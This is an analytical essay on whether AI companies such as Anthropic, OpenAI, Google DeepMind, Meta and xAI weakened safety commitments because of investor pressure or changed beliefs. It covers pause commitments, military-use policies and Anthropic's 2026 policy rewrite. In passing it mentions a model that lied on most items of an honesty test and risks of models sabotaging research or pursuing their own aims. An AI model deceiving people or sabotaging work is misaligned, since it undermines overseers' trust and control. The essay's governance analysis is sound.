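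Google DeepMind and Meta, which have their own cash, kept their commitments for about a year on average, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which rely on outside capital, kept theirs for nearly two. This is the opposite of what would be expected if the need for capital led companies to weaken their commitments. By calendar date, a company with its own cash was the first to weaken its commitments, and another was the last.

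This pattern is fragile, though. If we count Google DeepMind's commitment as lasting until version 3.0 removed it in September 2025, it lasted 16 months, the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's founders set up the company to work on safety, so they may have kept their commitment longer despite financial pressure. A company also gives up nothing by keeping a pause commitment until its models come close to the danger level, so a company whose models trail the leaders can easily keep one. How long each commitment lasted may therefore depend more on how soon the company came close to having to pause than on its finances.

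### Military work at OpenAI, Meta and Google

In January 2024 OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" from the uses it prohibited. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI made the change quietly and kept a separate ban on using its tools to "develop or use weapons". Around the same time, the company began working on cybersecurity tools with the US Department of Defense and its research agency, DARPA.

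OpenAI made its public case for such work later. In October 2024 it published its approach to national security, the same day the White House issued a memorandum on the subject. In December it agreed to help the weapons maker Anduril defend US and allied forces against drones. By 2026 it was citing "growing threats from potential adversaries" that were adding AI to their own systems. A reason OpenAI gave in 2026 is poor evidence of why it changed its policy in 2024, especially since it signed large military contracts in between.

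Meta followed in November 2024. It kept its general ban on military use of its Llama models but made an exception for US agencies, defence contractors and four close allies. It later extended the exception to NATO and several more countries.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a blog post, citing a "complex geopolitical landscape" and arguing that democracies should lead in AI for national security.

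OpenAI moved ten months before Meta and nearly 13 months before Google, which fits capital dependence. But military contracts could not have met OpenAI's need for money. Its June 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, or 0.5% of the $40 billion it had arranged to raise that spring. Investors might have valued the contracts as a sign of future growth, but nothing in the public record shows that they asked for the change.

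Google's history is more informative than the comparison with OpenAI. In 2017 it began helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven, a contract worth less than $10 million. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest and at least a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. It also withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion military cloud contract, saying the work might conflict with its new AI Principles. A company that badly needed revenue would have found the larger contract harder to refuse.

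Over the next few years Google became more willing to do military work. In 2021 it and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract to supply Israel's government and military, and in 2022 it won a place on a $9 billion Pentagon cloud programme. These contracts show that Google's conduct was changing before its principles did, though they didn't necessarily break the 2018 pledge, which covered weapons and certain kinds of surveillance.

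Google was highly profitable both when it refused the work and when it accepted it. Its wealth may have helped it afford to refuse, but can't explain why it later accepted. Demand from the government had grown, and so had competition from companies willing to meet it. Google's leaders had also become less willing to give way to staff. The company dismissed more than 50 employees in 2024 after protests over the Israeli contract. In April 2026, about 600 employees asked its chief executive not to deepen its work with the Pentagon. On 1 May, reports confirmed that the Pentagon had reached a deal to use Google's Gemini models on classified networks.

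### Competitor clauses at companies with and without cash

OpenAI's clause lets it "adjust its requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It must first conclude that the change won't increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind has broader permission than OpenAI to weigh its own risk against its competitors'. OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival's release, whereas Google DeepMind can make the comparison whenever rivals' models are already dangerous enough. Anthropic's current policy allows a similar comparison, but its board and its public-benefit trust must explicitly approve any decision in which the comparison is a major factor.

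One of the index's reviewers thought every developer had accepted the same principle, that a company need not apply its rules strictly if its rivals lack similar ones. Like Stelling and colleagues, the reviewers feared a race to the bottom.

The clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are weak evidence that competition was their real concern, because a company worried about money might still prefer to write about rivals. Google is not short of cash, so this problem applies much less to Google DeepMind. Its clause is better evidence of concern about competition than OpenAI's, even though OpenAI wrote its clause first.

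The companies' statements about a joint pause also suggest that a shortage of money isn't the main obstacle to stopping. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three made this conditional on well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms that others could verify. None offered to stop first, even though Google could afford to do so more easily than the others. But a company can endorse a pause without giving anything up, so these statements are weaker evidence than a decision to delay a product.

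### Breaking a rule and rewriting it

A company can get around its own rules without rewriting them. Gallagher sorts the Midas Project's recent cases by whether the company evaded, ignored or rewrote its rules.

xAI is her example of ignoring a rule. In August 2025 it published a framework that ruled out releasing a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they have reason to think false. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI's defence was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models often do. Grok 4.1 Thinking, a later model, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

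According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI also wrote in its framework that the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a particular test identifies. A company whose policy includes such a sentence can exceed its own limit and still claim to have followed the policy as a whole.

Google's case is harder to judge. On 12 February 2026 it released an upgraded version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The upgrade scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

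Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for a week while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. Google may still have tested the new model privately, but the complaint is mainly that outsiders could not check.

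OpenAI's dispute, also from February 2026, was about what one sentence meant. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI classified as High in cyber capability. Critics said this classification required safeguards against a model acting on its own aims. OpenAI said those safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it admitted it could not robustly measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the original wording was clear.

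A comparison between companies has to count both rewritten policies and broken rules. Counting only rewritten policies would make it seem that xAI kept its honesty limit, while counting only broken rules would miss Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026. A company has little need to delete a rule it is willing to ignore, so a rewrite may mean that the company takes its rules seriously and wants to avoid breaking one.

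California law also affects whether a company rewrites a safety rule or breaks it. A developer can avoid the state's fines by rewriting a rule before breaking it, provided it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law took effect in January 2026, after xAI released Grok Code Fast 1. Since then, companies may have rewritten more rules and broken fewer because of the law rather than because of investors or rivals.

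On either count, the companies do not divide clearly by their source of funding. The clearest breach was at xAI, which raised money from investors. The two disputed cases came a week apart, one at OpenAI and the other at Google.

### Shareholders, lenders and parent companies

Google and Meta are an imperfect comparison because, even with their own cash, they face financial pressure from shareholders who want profits. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, as Google's founders do at its parent company, Alphabet, so other shareholders can't vote the leaders out. But they can sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it harder to keep staff who are paid partly in shares.

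Profitable companies also borrow, including to build data centres. A lender earns the agreed interest however successful a product is, so debt gives a company less reason to rush than new shareholders might. But a company that borrows heavily against future AI revenue has less freedom to delay the products meant to earn that revenue.

Google DeepMind's staff write its safety framework, but its parent company, Alphabet, decides how much money they get. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 on terms that kept its technology out of military and surveillance work. By 2026, the Pentagon had a deal to use Gemini on classified networks. Someone inside DeepMind might see this as capital dependence, with Alphabet in place of outside investors.

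If all these financial pressures have the same effect as the need for new investors, the comparison will understate how much money matters.

### Why four reversals are not four observations

The companies watch one another, so each reversal may have made the next one easier. By the time Meta replaced its "Stop" instruction, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already changed their commitments, and Meta could see that this had done them little harm.

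A second cash-rich company's reversal adds little evidence against capital dependence if that company mostly followed the first. In the earlier Bayes example, which used invented figures, the probability of capital dependence started at 0.30 and fell to 0.20 when one cash-rich rival made the same change. If a second cash-rich company had decided independently, the probability would fall further, to 0.12. But if the second company mostly followed the first, with an 80% chance of doing so under competition and 70% under the other explanations, the two reversals together would lower the probability only to 0.19.

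Copying can also hide the effect of needing capital, because Google might relax a rule only to keep up with a rival that relaxed its own to please investors. This could have happened with military work, where OpenAI relaxed its rule first. Copying is a poor explanation for the weakening of pause commitments, because Google DeepMind softened its own two months before OpenAI rewrote its framework.

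### Changes in government policy

Governments changed what they wanted from all these companies at about the same time. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth said he wanted military AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". By May, eight companies had agreed to let the US military use their models on classified networks. The same demand from a shared customer can lead both rich and poor companies to make similar reversals.

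The change of administration in January 2025 can't explain the earliest cases, since OpenAI had relaxed its policy a year before and Meta two months before. Google changed its policy 15 days after the inauguration, which fits this explanation better, although its military cloud contracts were much older.

Safety laws may have had a similar effect on the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller versions as deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. A company already rewriting its framework for legal reasons can conveniently remove an old promise at the same time, whatever its motive. Meta removed its "Stop" instruction in one such rewrite.

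Government pressure on several companies is most useful as a test when they respond differently. In February 2026 Anthropic, which still relied on investors, refused the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of its models and lost the Pentagon's business. Google could have withstood that loss far more easily, but it did not publicly seek limits as firm as Anthropic's before its own deal in May.

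## Anthropic's dropped pause commitment and the claim of changed beliefs

We can learn little about leaders' beliefs by comparing companies' finances. Anthropic is the best case for studying those beliefs because it explained its February 2026 reversal at length. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also gave his account, and several employees argued about the decision in public.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

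Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, give real help with biological weapons. When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew more about models at those levels.

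The pause commitment followed from these levels. Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, if it became able to build them faster than it could apply the matching safeguards. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once quoted this commitment to a critic who had called the policy unclear. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

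The commitment always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic could at first loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception into the competitor clause, numbered 7.1.7 in version 2. This let Anthropic loosen its restrictions if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger.

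Anthropic could also revise the whole policy, but it continued to present it as a promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

### When Anthropic would still delay

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its ASL-3 safeguards among its own plans. It moved protection against theft by state hackers, which staff had expected ASL-4 to require, to the industry recommendations. Anthropic said it could not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

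An appendix sets out how Anthropic would respond to its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Safeguards at least as good as theirs overall | Yes, until it has them |
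| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" is a high bar, which in version 3.0 meant that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. The first two promises also require information about rivals' unreleased models, which Karnofsky admits is very hard to get. Anthropic has not promised to delay in perhaps the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and some have weak safeguards.

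According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. They say it now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic (2026) clarified in its revision log in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Any company is free to do that, so the clarification is not a commitment outsiders can hold Anthropic to.

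### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. The first was that its tests had produced ambiguous results. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

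Anthropic had the same problem with AI research. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling out that ability was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like.

This is a good reason to doubt that test results would persuade governments to act, but a weaker reason to drop a promise to pause. When Anthropic faced the same kind of uncertainty in May 2025, it chose more caution and activated its ASL-3 safeguards before anyone had shown they were necessary.

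The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models approached dangerous levels, but the US government instead prioritized competitiveness and growth.

Third, Anthropic said that no company could achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

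Anthropic emphasized competition in the policy itself. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Kaplan made the same point when he spoke of rivals "blazing ahead". Anthropic also acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Its thresholds had not yet forced it to stop, so it was acting on a forecast about competition.

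Other leaders shared that forecast. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help. Google DeepMind doesn't need outside investors, so a need for capital is unlikely to explain its chief executive's view.

### Karnofsky's account

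Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy. His best-known argument for the rewrite is that the old policy pressured staff not to declare dangerous capabilities.

Most people understood the policy to mean that Anthropic would have to slow down or stop if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky thought this could badly damage the company while doing the public little good, because rivals would continue. Staff therefore had a reason to conclude that a model fell short of the threshold, or that the safeguards were nearly ready. He argued that it is easier to report a high risk honestly when the finding no longer triggers a pause.

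The argument is plausible, and Williams and Freund take the problem seriously. But the argument depends on a pause being expensive. Karnofsky wanted to protect risk assessment from motivated reasoning by removing the commitment to pause after an unwelcome answer. The expense of pausing also gave Anthropic's leaders a motive to find his argument convincing.

Karnofsky also ranked the reasons differently from his employer. He said he had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely, so this had not prompted the revision. He saw the revision mainly as a way to correct design flaws. Both accounts may be honest, but they show that even within Anthropic "changed beliefs" could refer to different beliefs.

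### Was the evidence new?

| Reason | Kind | Did Anthropic foresee it in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests give ambiguous results | Evidence | It underestimated the problem |
| The US government is reluctant to regulate | Politics | No, it hoped for cooperation |
| One company cannot achieve the strongest safeguards | Evidence, made worse by competition | Yes |
| Rivals would continue during a pause | Competition | Yes, though its exception was narrow |
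| Fear of a pause distorts risk assessment | Evidence about the policy's effects | It did not mention this in its review of its original hopes |

The third row is the most surprising. According to Anthropic, the company recognised when it wrote the first policy that it would probably find the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It hoped that governments would be helping by then, but the prospect of that help changed.

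The dates also help test whether Anthropic sincerely changed its beliefs, because a sincere change should come after the evidence for it. Karnofsky began pushing for the new approach in February 2025. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by thezvi, said that many staff could see early discussion of something similar in January. The rewrite began before Anthropic activated ASL-3 and spent nine months failing to establish how dangerous its models were. That experience may have strengthened the case for the rewrite, but it can't have been the original reason.

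These dates also weaken one financial explanation, because the February 2026 funding round cannot have inspired a proposal that was already a year old. The round could still have affected the final decision, since thezvi had confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently". The earlier date does not rule out a financial motive, because Anthropic closed another round in March 2025, just after Karnofsky began his push.

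### Had the authors said similar things before?

Karnofsky made this argument before it became useful, which makes it less likely that he was engaged in motivated reasoning. When METR introduced responsible scaling policies in 2023, it suggested that a developer might continue if others were creating unacceptable risks and the developer had tried every other way to stop them. Karnofsky later recommended such escape clauses in his own writing. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and is one of Anthropic's harshest critics, agreed that Karnofsky had been clear with him about this.

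Critics pointed out that Karnofsky had also described if-then commitments as including delays "if needed", without adding that rivals must delay too. He replied that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that he had discussed escape clauses in the same essay.

His consistency suggests that he is sincere, but it complicates the claim that beliefs changed. He already thought that a careful company should not slow down alone, and he was not at Anthropic when it made the original promise. The change was partly in who was responsible for the policy. An organisation can reverse its position without anybody changing their mind, by giving the job to someone who never fully shared the old one. That leaves open why Anthropic's leaders backed him, which the public record doesn't explain.

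Karnofsky did change his mind about some things. He came to think that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had supposed, and that capability tests reveal less than he had expected.

Clause 7.1.7 is weaker evidence that Anthropic as a company was consistent. It applied only after a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, as thezvi objects, Anthropic can pass the threshold first. The 2023 version of METR's exception also required a company using it to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

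Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy and using the exception when the time came. He rejected this because he doubted that anyone would be alarmed, and feared that other companies would learn to scrap commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He also thought that having one plan for daily work and a much more ambitious one in the policy would confuse staff.

### Which duties grew and which shrank

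If Anthropic's beliefs had followed the evidence wherever it led, one would expect some revisions to be inconvenient. Some of them were.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Doubled the maximum time between full tests, to six months; a model's ability to copy itself would prompt more tests rather than automatic safeguards | Added a threshold for AI research, and written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
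| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from a security standard | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Removed the pause commitment and made stronger security a recommendation | Required a public safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, which also cover some internal models |
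| 3.2, April 2026 | | Allowed Anthropic's public-benefit trust to request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |

The changes in version 3.0 are still convenient for Anthropic. It gave up a duty that could have stopped its main product, and took on duties to publish information and set goals. Although the Risk Reports matter, they are far less burdensome than a pause. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, estimate the overall danger and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. Writing an earlier report of this kind helped Karnofsky and his colleagues find the weakest parts of their safeguards.

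Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. It must obtain outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that matters for judging the risk. Some of what the reports contain resembles what California and the EU already expect from developers, so not all of this is a voluntary sacrifice.

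Their most useful suggestion for testing sincerity is that Anthropic could have promised a minimum safety staff or budget, or required board approval for any model above a certain capability level. None of these would have required Anthropic to pause while rivals continued, so if competition were the only obstacle, it could have adopted them along with the rewrite. The trust's new powers in April were a partial step toward such commitments.

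Anthropic also dropped the entry-level researcher threshold in version 3.0, two weeks after admitting how hard it was to rule out that a model had crossed it. Under the old policy, crossing it would have required Anthropic to show how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic had already published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6, so dropping the threshold didn't save it the work, even though the timing looks convenient.

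Anthropic later made the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. By version 3.4, in July 2026, a model had to replace scarce, world-class expertise to meet it, whereas "significantly" helping a capable team used to be enough. But Anthropic had also lowered the required scale of harm from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it.

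### The revision of 14 May 2025

A much smaller revision raises the same question. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard. The footnote listed attackers that Anthropic did not have to be able to prevent from stealing a model. The old version explicitly listed only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one listed all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic activated ASL-3, so the amendment came just before the standard first applied.

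In its changelog, Anthropic argued that these insiders mattered little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. For weapons, it worried that many people would use an unguarded model, but thought this was more likely to happen through jailbreaks, which trick a model past its safeguards, than through theft. For AI research, it worried that a model might sabotage work inside the company, which could happen without anyone stealing the model.

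These are reasonable arguments, but none of them relies on a new finding. Anthropic could have made them in October 2024, when it last clarified which attackers the standard covered. Karnofsky later said that some staff had believed the standard required protection even against technical employees with authorised access to the model, and that he thought this unrealistic in the time available. The changelog does not mention this, and Karnofsky does not say that it was why Anthropic changed the footnote. If it was, both the deadline and the analysis of the threats influenced the change.

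The timing is only weak evidence that the change was made for convenience. A random date between the October 2024 revision and the release of Opus 4 would fall in the last eight days only about 4% of the time (8 / 219). But people tend to find problems in a rule when they have to apply it, so sincere corrections should cluster before a deadline too. If 40% of sincere corrections and 60% of convenient ones came that late, the timing would favour convenience by only 1.5 to 1.

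A record of whether Anthropic could already meet the old requirement would be better evidence. If it could, it had little to gain from the revision, and its stated reason becomes more credible. If security staff had warned that they would not meet the requirement by the launch date, convenience becomes the better explanation. Anthropic has not published such a record. thezvi sums up the policy's history by saying that Anthropic changed its requirements "somewhat when inconvenient".

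### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics and defenders of version 3.0 agree more than their arguments suggest. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it given the company's goals, though he would prefer that Anthropic stop scaling and campaign for a pause. He still thinks Anthropic should be held accountable for breaking a promise, even if breaking it was the right decision.

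Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him so that he couldn't give in to the Sirens. According to thezvi, people relied on such assurances, and breaking them will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's promises. He still thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its own rule.

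Hubinger replied that his remarks in the earlier exchange were about where the policy drew its lines, and that he had not claimed the lines would never move. He also said his case for such policies had depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he now thinks extremely unlikely. Habryka answered that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

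Hubinger's defence is hard to reconcile with how most readers would have understood him. But he had once predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause at some point, which suggests he, at least, took the commitment seriously and wasn't using it as marketing.

Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be and was now looking for the firm commitments that would do the most good. Habryka objected that a commitment isn't firm if the company is still trying out different ones.

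Thomas accepted more of the criticism than either colleague did. He felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the first version, although he thought the new one was better. He said that Anthropic and its employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. He was also frustrated that critics spent so little time on whether the new policy was any good.

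These employees regretted what Anthropic had said but supported what it was now doing. Karnofsky mentions a debate inside the company about whether the roadmap would motivate people as strongly as the threat of a pause. Outsiders can't tell how many staff opposed the change, because unhappy employees may have kept quiet or left.

The reaction of people outside the company is better evidence. Williams and Freund disliked the update at first, especially the loss of the pause commitment, but became more positive after studying it. They thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. If only people with Anthropic shares had accepted the argument, it would look much more like motivated reasoning. However, Williams and Freund were less worried than others partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause,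 so they weren't necessarily persuaded that pausing would be wrong.

### What staff stood to gain

Habryka also pointed to the money that employees had made. He said that the senior staff who gave him assurances had benefited because critics left them alone, and that each was now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. Karnofsky, too, has a large interest in the company through his marriage to Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder.

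This is a good reason not to take their account of their own motives on trust. It is less helpful for explaining the change, because many of the same people already held shares when they defended the pause commitment. The incentive did grow, since Anthropic's valuation rose nearly a hundredfold between the promise and its removal. But they would have this incentive even if Anthropic never needed another investor, so it isn't evidence that the company depends on outside capital.

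The commitment may have helped Anthropic raise money. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, suggested in an exchange quoted by thezvi that the company had used it to recruit people worried about safety and perhaps, though he could not confirm this, to attract investors with the same concern. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He declined to discuss fundraising, except to note that Anthropic's first major round came well before the policy. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about investors, the need for capital gave Anthropic a reason to make the commitment as well as a reason to drop it.

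### Legal exposure under SB 53

California's SB 53 could explain why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment even if its beliefs had not changed, because the law fines developers that break their own published frameworks. Anthropic removed the commitment less than two months after the law took effect, and it had already covered its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

In version 3.0, Anthropic said it wanted to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important and handle legal requirements elsewhere. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk using specific thresholds, while Anthropic uses the term in its ordinary sense. These are sensible reasons for having two documents, but they don't rule out the legal motive Gallagher suspects.

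Legal exposure probably wasn't the original reason for removing the pause commitment, because Karnofsky began his campaign in February 2025 and California's governor did not sign SB 53 until that September. The law didn't start the rewrite, though it could have made it more urgent or affected the final wording. Anthropic would have had a stronger legal motive if Gallagher is wrong and the law still covered the voluntary policy, which only a court could settle.

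Anthropic's commitment in Europe also complicates this explanation. The company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers should proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. Removing a similar promise from its voluntary policy doesn't release Anthropic from the code. But developers judge the risks themselves, so the code leaves more room for interpretation than the old rule did.

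### Sincere updating or motivated reasoning?

It is unusually hard to tell whether Anthropic's leaders would have accepted the same arguments if they had nothing to gain. Their main argument is that if Anthropic paused alone, it would lose its place at the frontier, and with it the ability to do useful safety research. Losing that place would also cost its investors and employees a great deal of money, so a hypothetical case without the financial loss would also lack much of the safety argument.

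METR offers a partial comparison because it worries about the same race but has no model to sell. In 2023 it accepted that a careful developer might sometimes have to keep going because others would. But METR had worked on the idea with Karnofsky, so its view wasn't independent of his. It also endorsed an exception only for desperate circumstances, which is much narrower than the latitude Anthropic gave itself in 2026.

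Motivated reasoning could also have played a part even if everything Karnofsky said was sincere. The leaders only had to find his argument more persuasive as the commitment became more expensive, and its cost was rising. Karnofsky reports that they saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or accepting similar delays. But leaders with no financial motive would also have examined the commitment more closely as it got closer to taking effect.

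Suppose approval at such a moment had a probability of 0.7 under motivated reasoning and 0.5 under sincere updating, and agreement from outsiders had probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. Together, the two observations would favour sincere updating by 1.07 to 1, which is almost no evidence either way.

Early drafts and board minutes could give better evidence of when the leaders accepted Karnofsky's argument. If they accepted it in early 2025 and needed a year to write the policy, sincere updating would be more likely. If they resisted it while the thresholds seemed distant and gave in when the thresholds were close, motivated reasoning would be more likely. Karnofsky describes the process as "very long and effortful", which could be consistent with either explanation.

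Anthropic's behavior when caution requires sacrifice would also be informative. thezvi expects the company to release its models almost regardless of which safeguards are available, and has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever makes a significant sacrifice to pause for an extended period.

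## When companies accepted costs for safety while raising money

If a company weakens its safety rules because it needs investors, we would expect it to also avoid expensive precautions while raising money. A decision to take such precautions during fundraising therefore tests the capital explanation. The test is strongest when investors could see the decision, the company gave something up by making it, and it could have chosen otherwise.

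How much such a decision proves depends on which version of the explanation it tests. Hermle and Leicht argued that even a developer that cares about safety must act as if it wanted only profit. If so, a company courting investors will not choose visible, costly restraint, and one clear exception would refute the explanation. A weaker version holds that the need for capital makes restraint less likely, but that other motives sometimes outweigh it. A single exception is only weak evidence against this version.

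### Anthropic's refusal to drop two military limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A source told Duffy and Eadicicco that the company thought AI was not reliable enough to operate weapons, and that no law yet covered the use of AI in mass surveillance.

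In the last week of February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday to comply. He threatened to end the contract, blacklist the company as a supply chain risk, and invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment that week but kept both military limits.

President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that Hegseth announced the blacklisting that Friday and issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March. He relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts.

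Anthropic won one case and lost the other. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had misused one of the laws and had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry about Claude refusing to cooperate during an operation, since it had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The majority did not require hostile intent by Anthropic, but the dissenting judge thought the law required it.

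The second designation is still in force. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

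The appeals court majority also concluded that the order followed from Anthropic's refusal of one contract term and had nothing to do with its advocacy on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), but the California judge thought the company's public statements mattered. If the appeals court is right, Anthropic could have avoided the whole penalty by accepting the term.

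### What the refusal cost

Even if the Pentagon had paid all $200 million in a single year, the contract would have added only about 4% to Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

Blacklisting threatened much more, because it also let the government stop its contractors from using Claude, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The Pentagon asked contractors to certify that they did not use Anthropic's products. In June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, according to Nolan.

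Anthropic gained many more customers than it may have lost. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that the number paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Sales might have grown even faster without the dispute. Anthropic's leaders also could not have known in February that new business would outweigh any they lost, so the refusal was riskier than it looks now.

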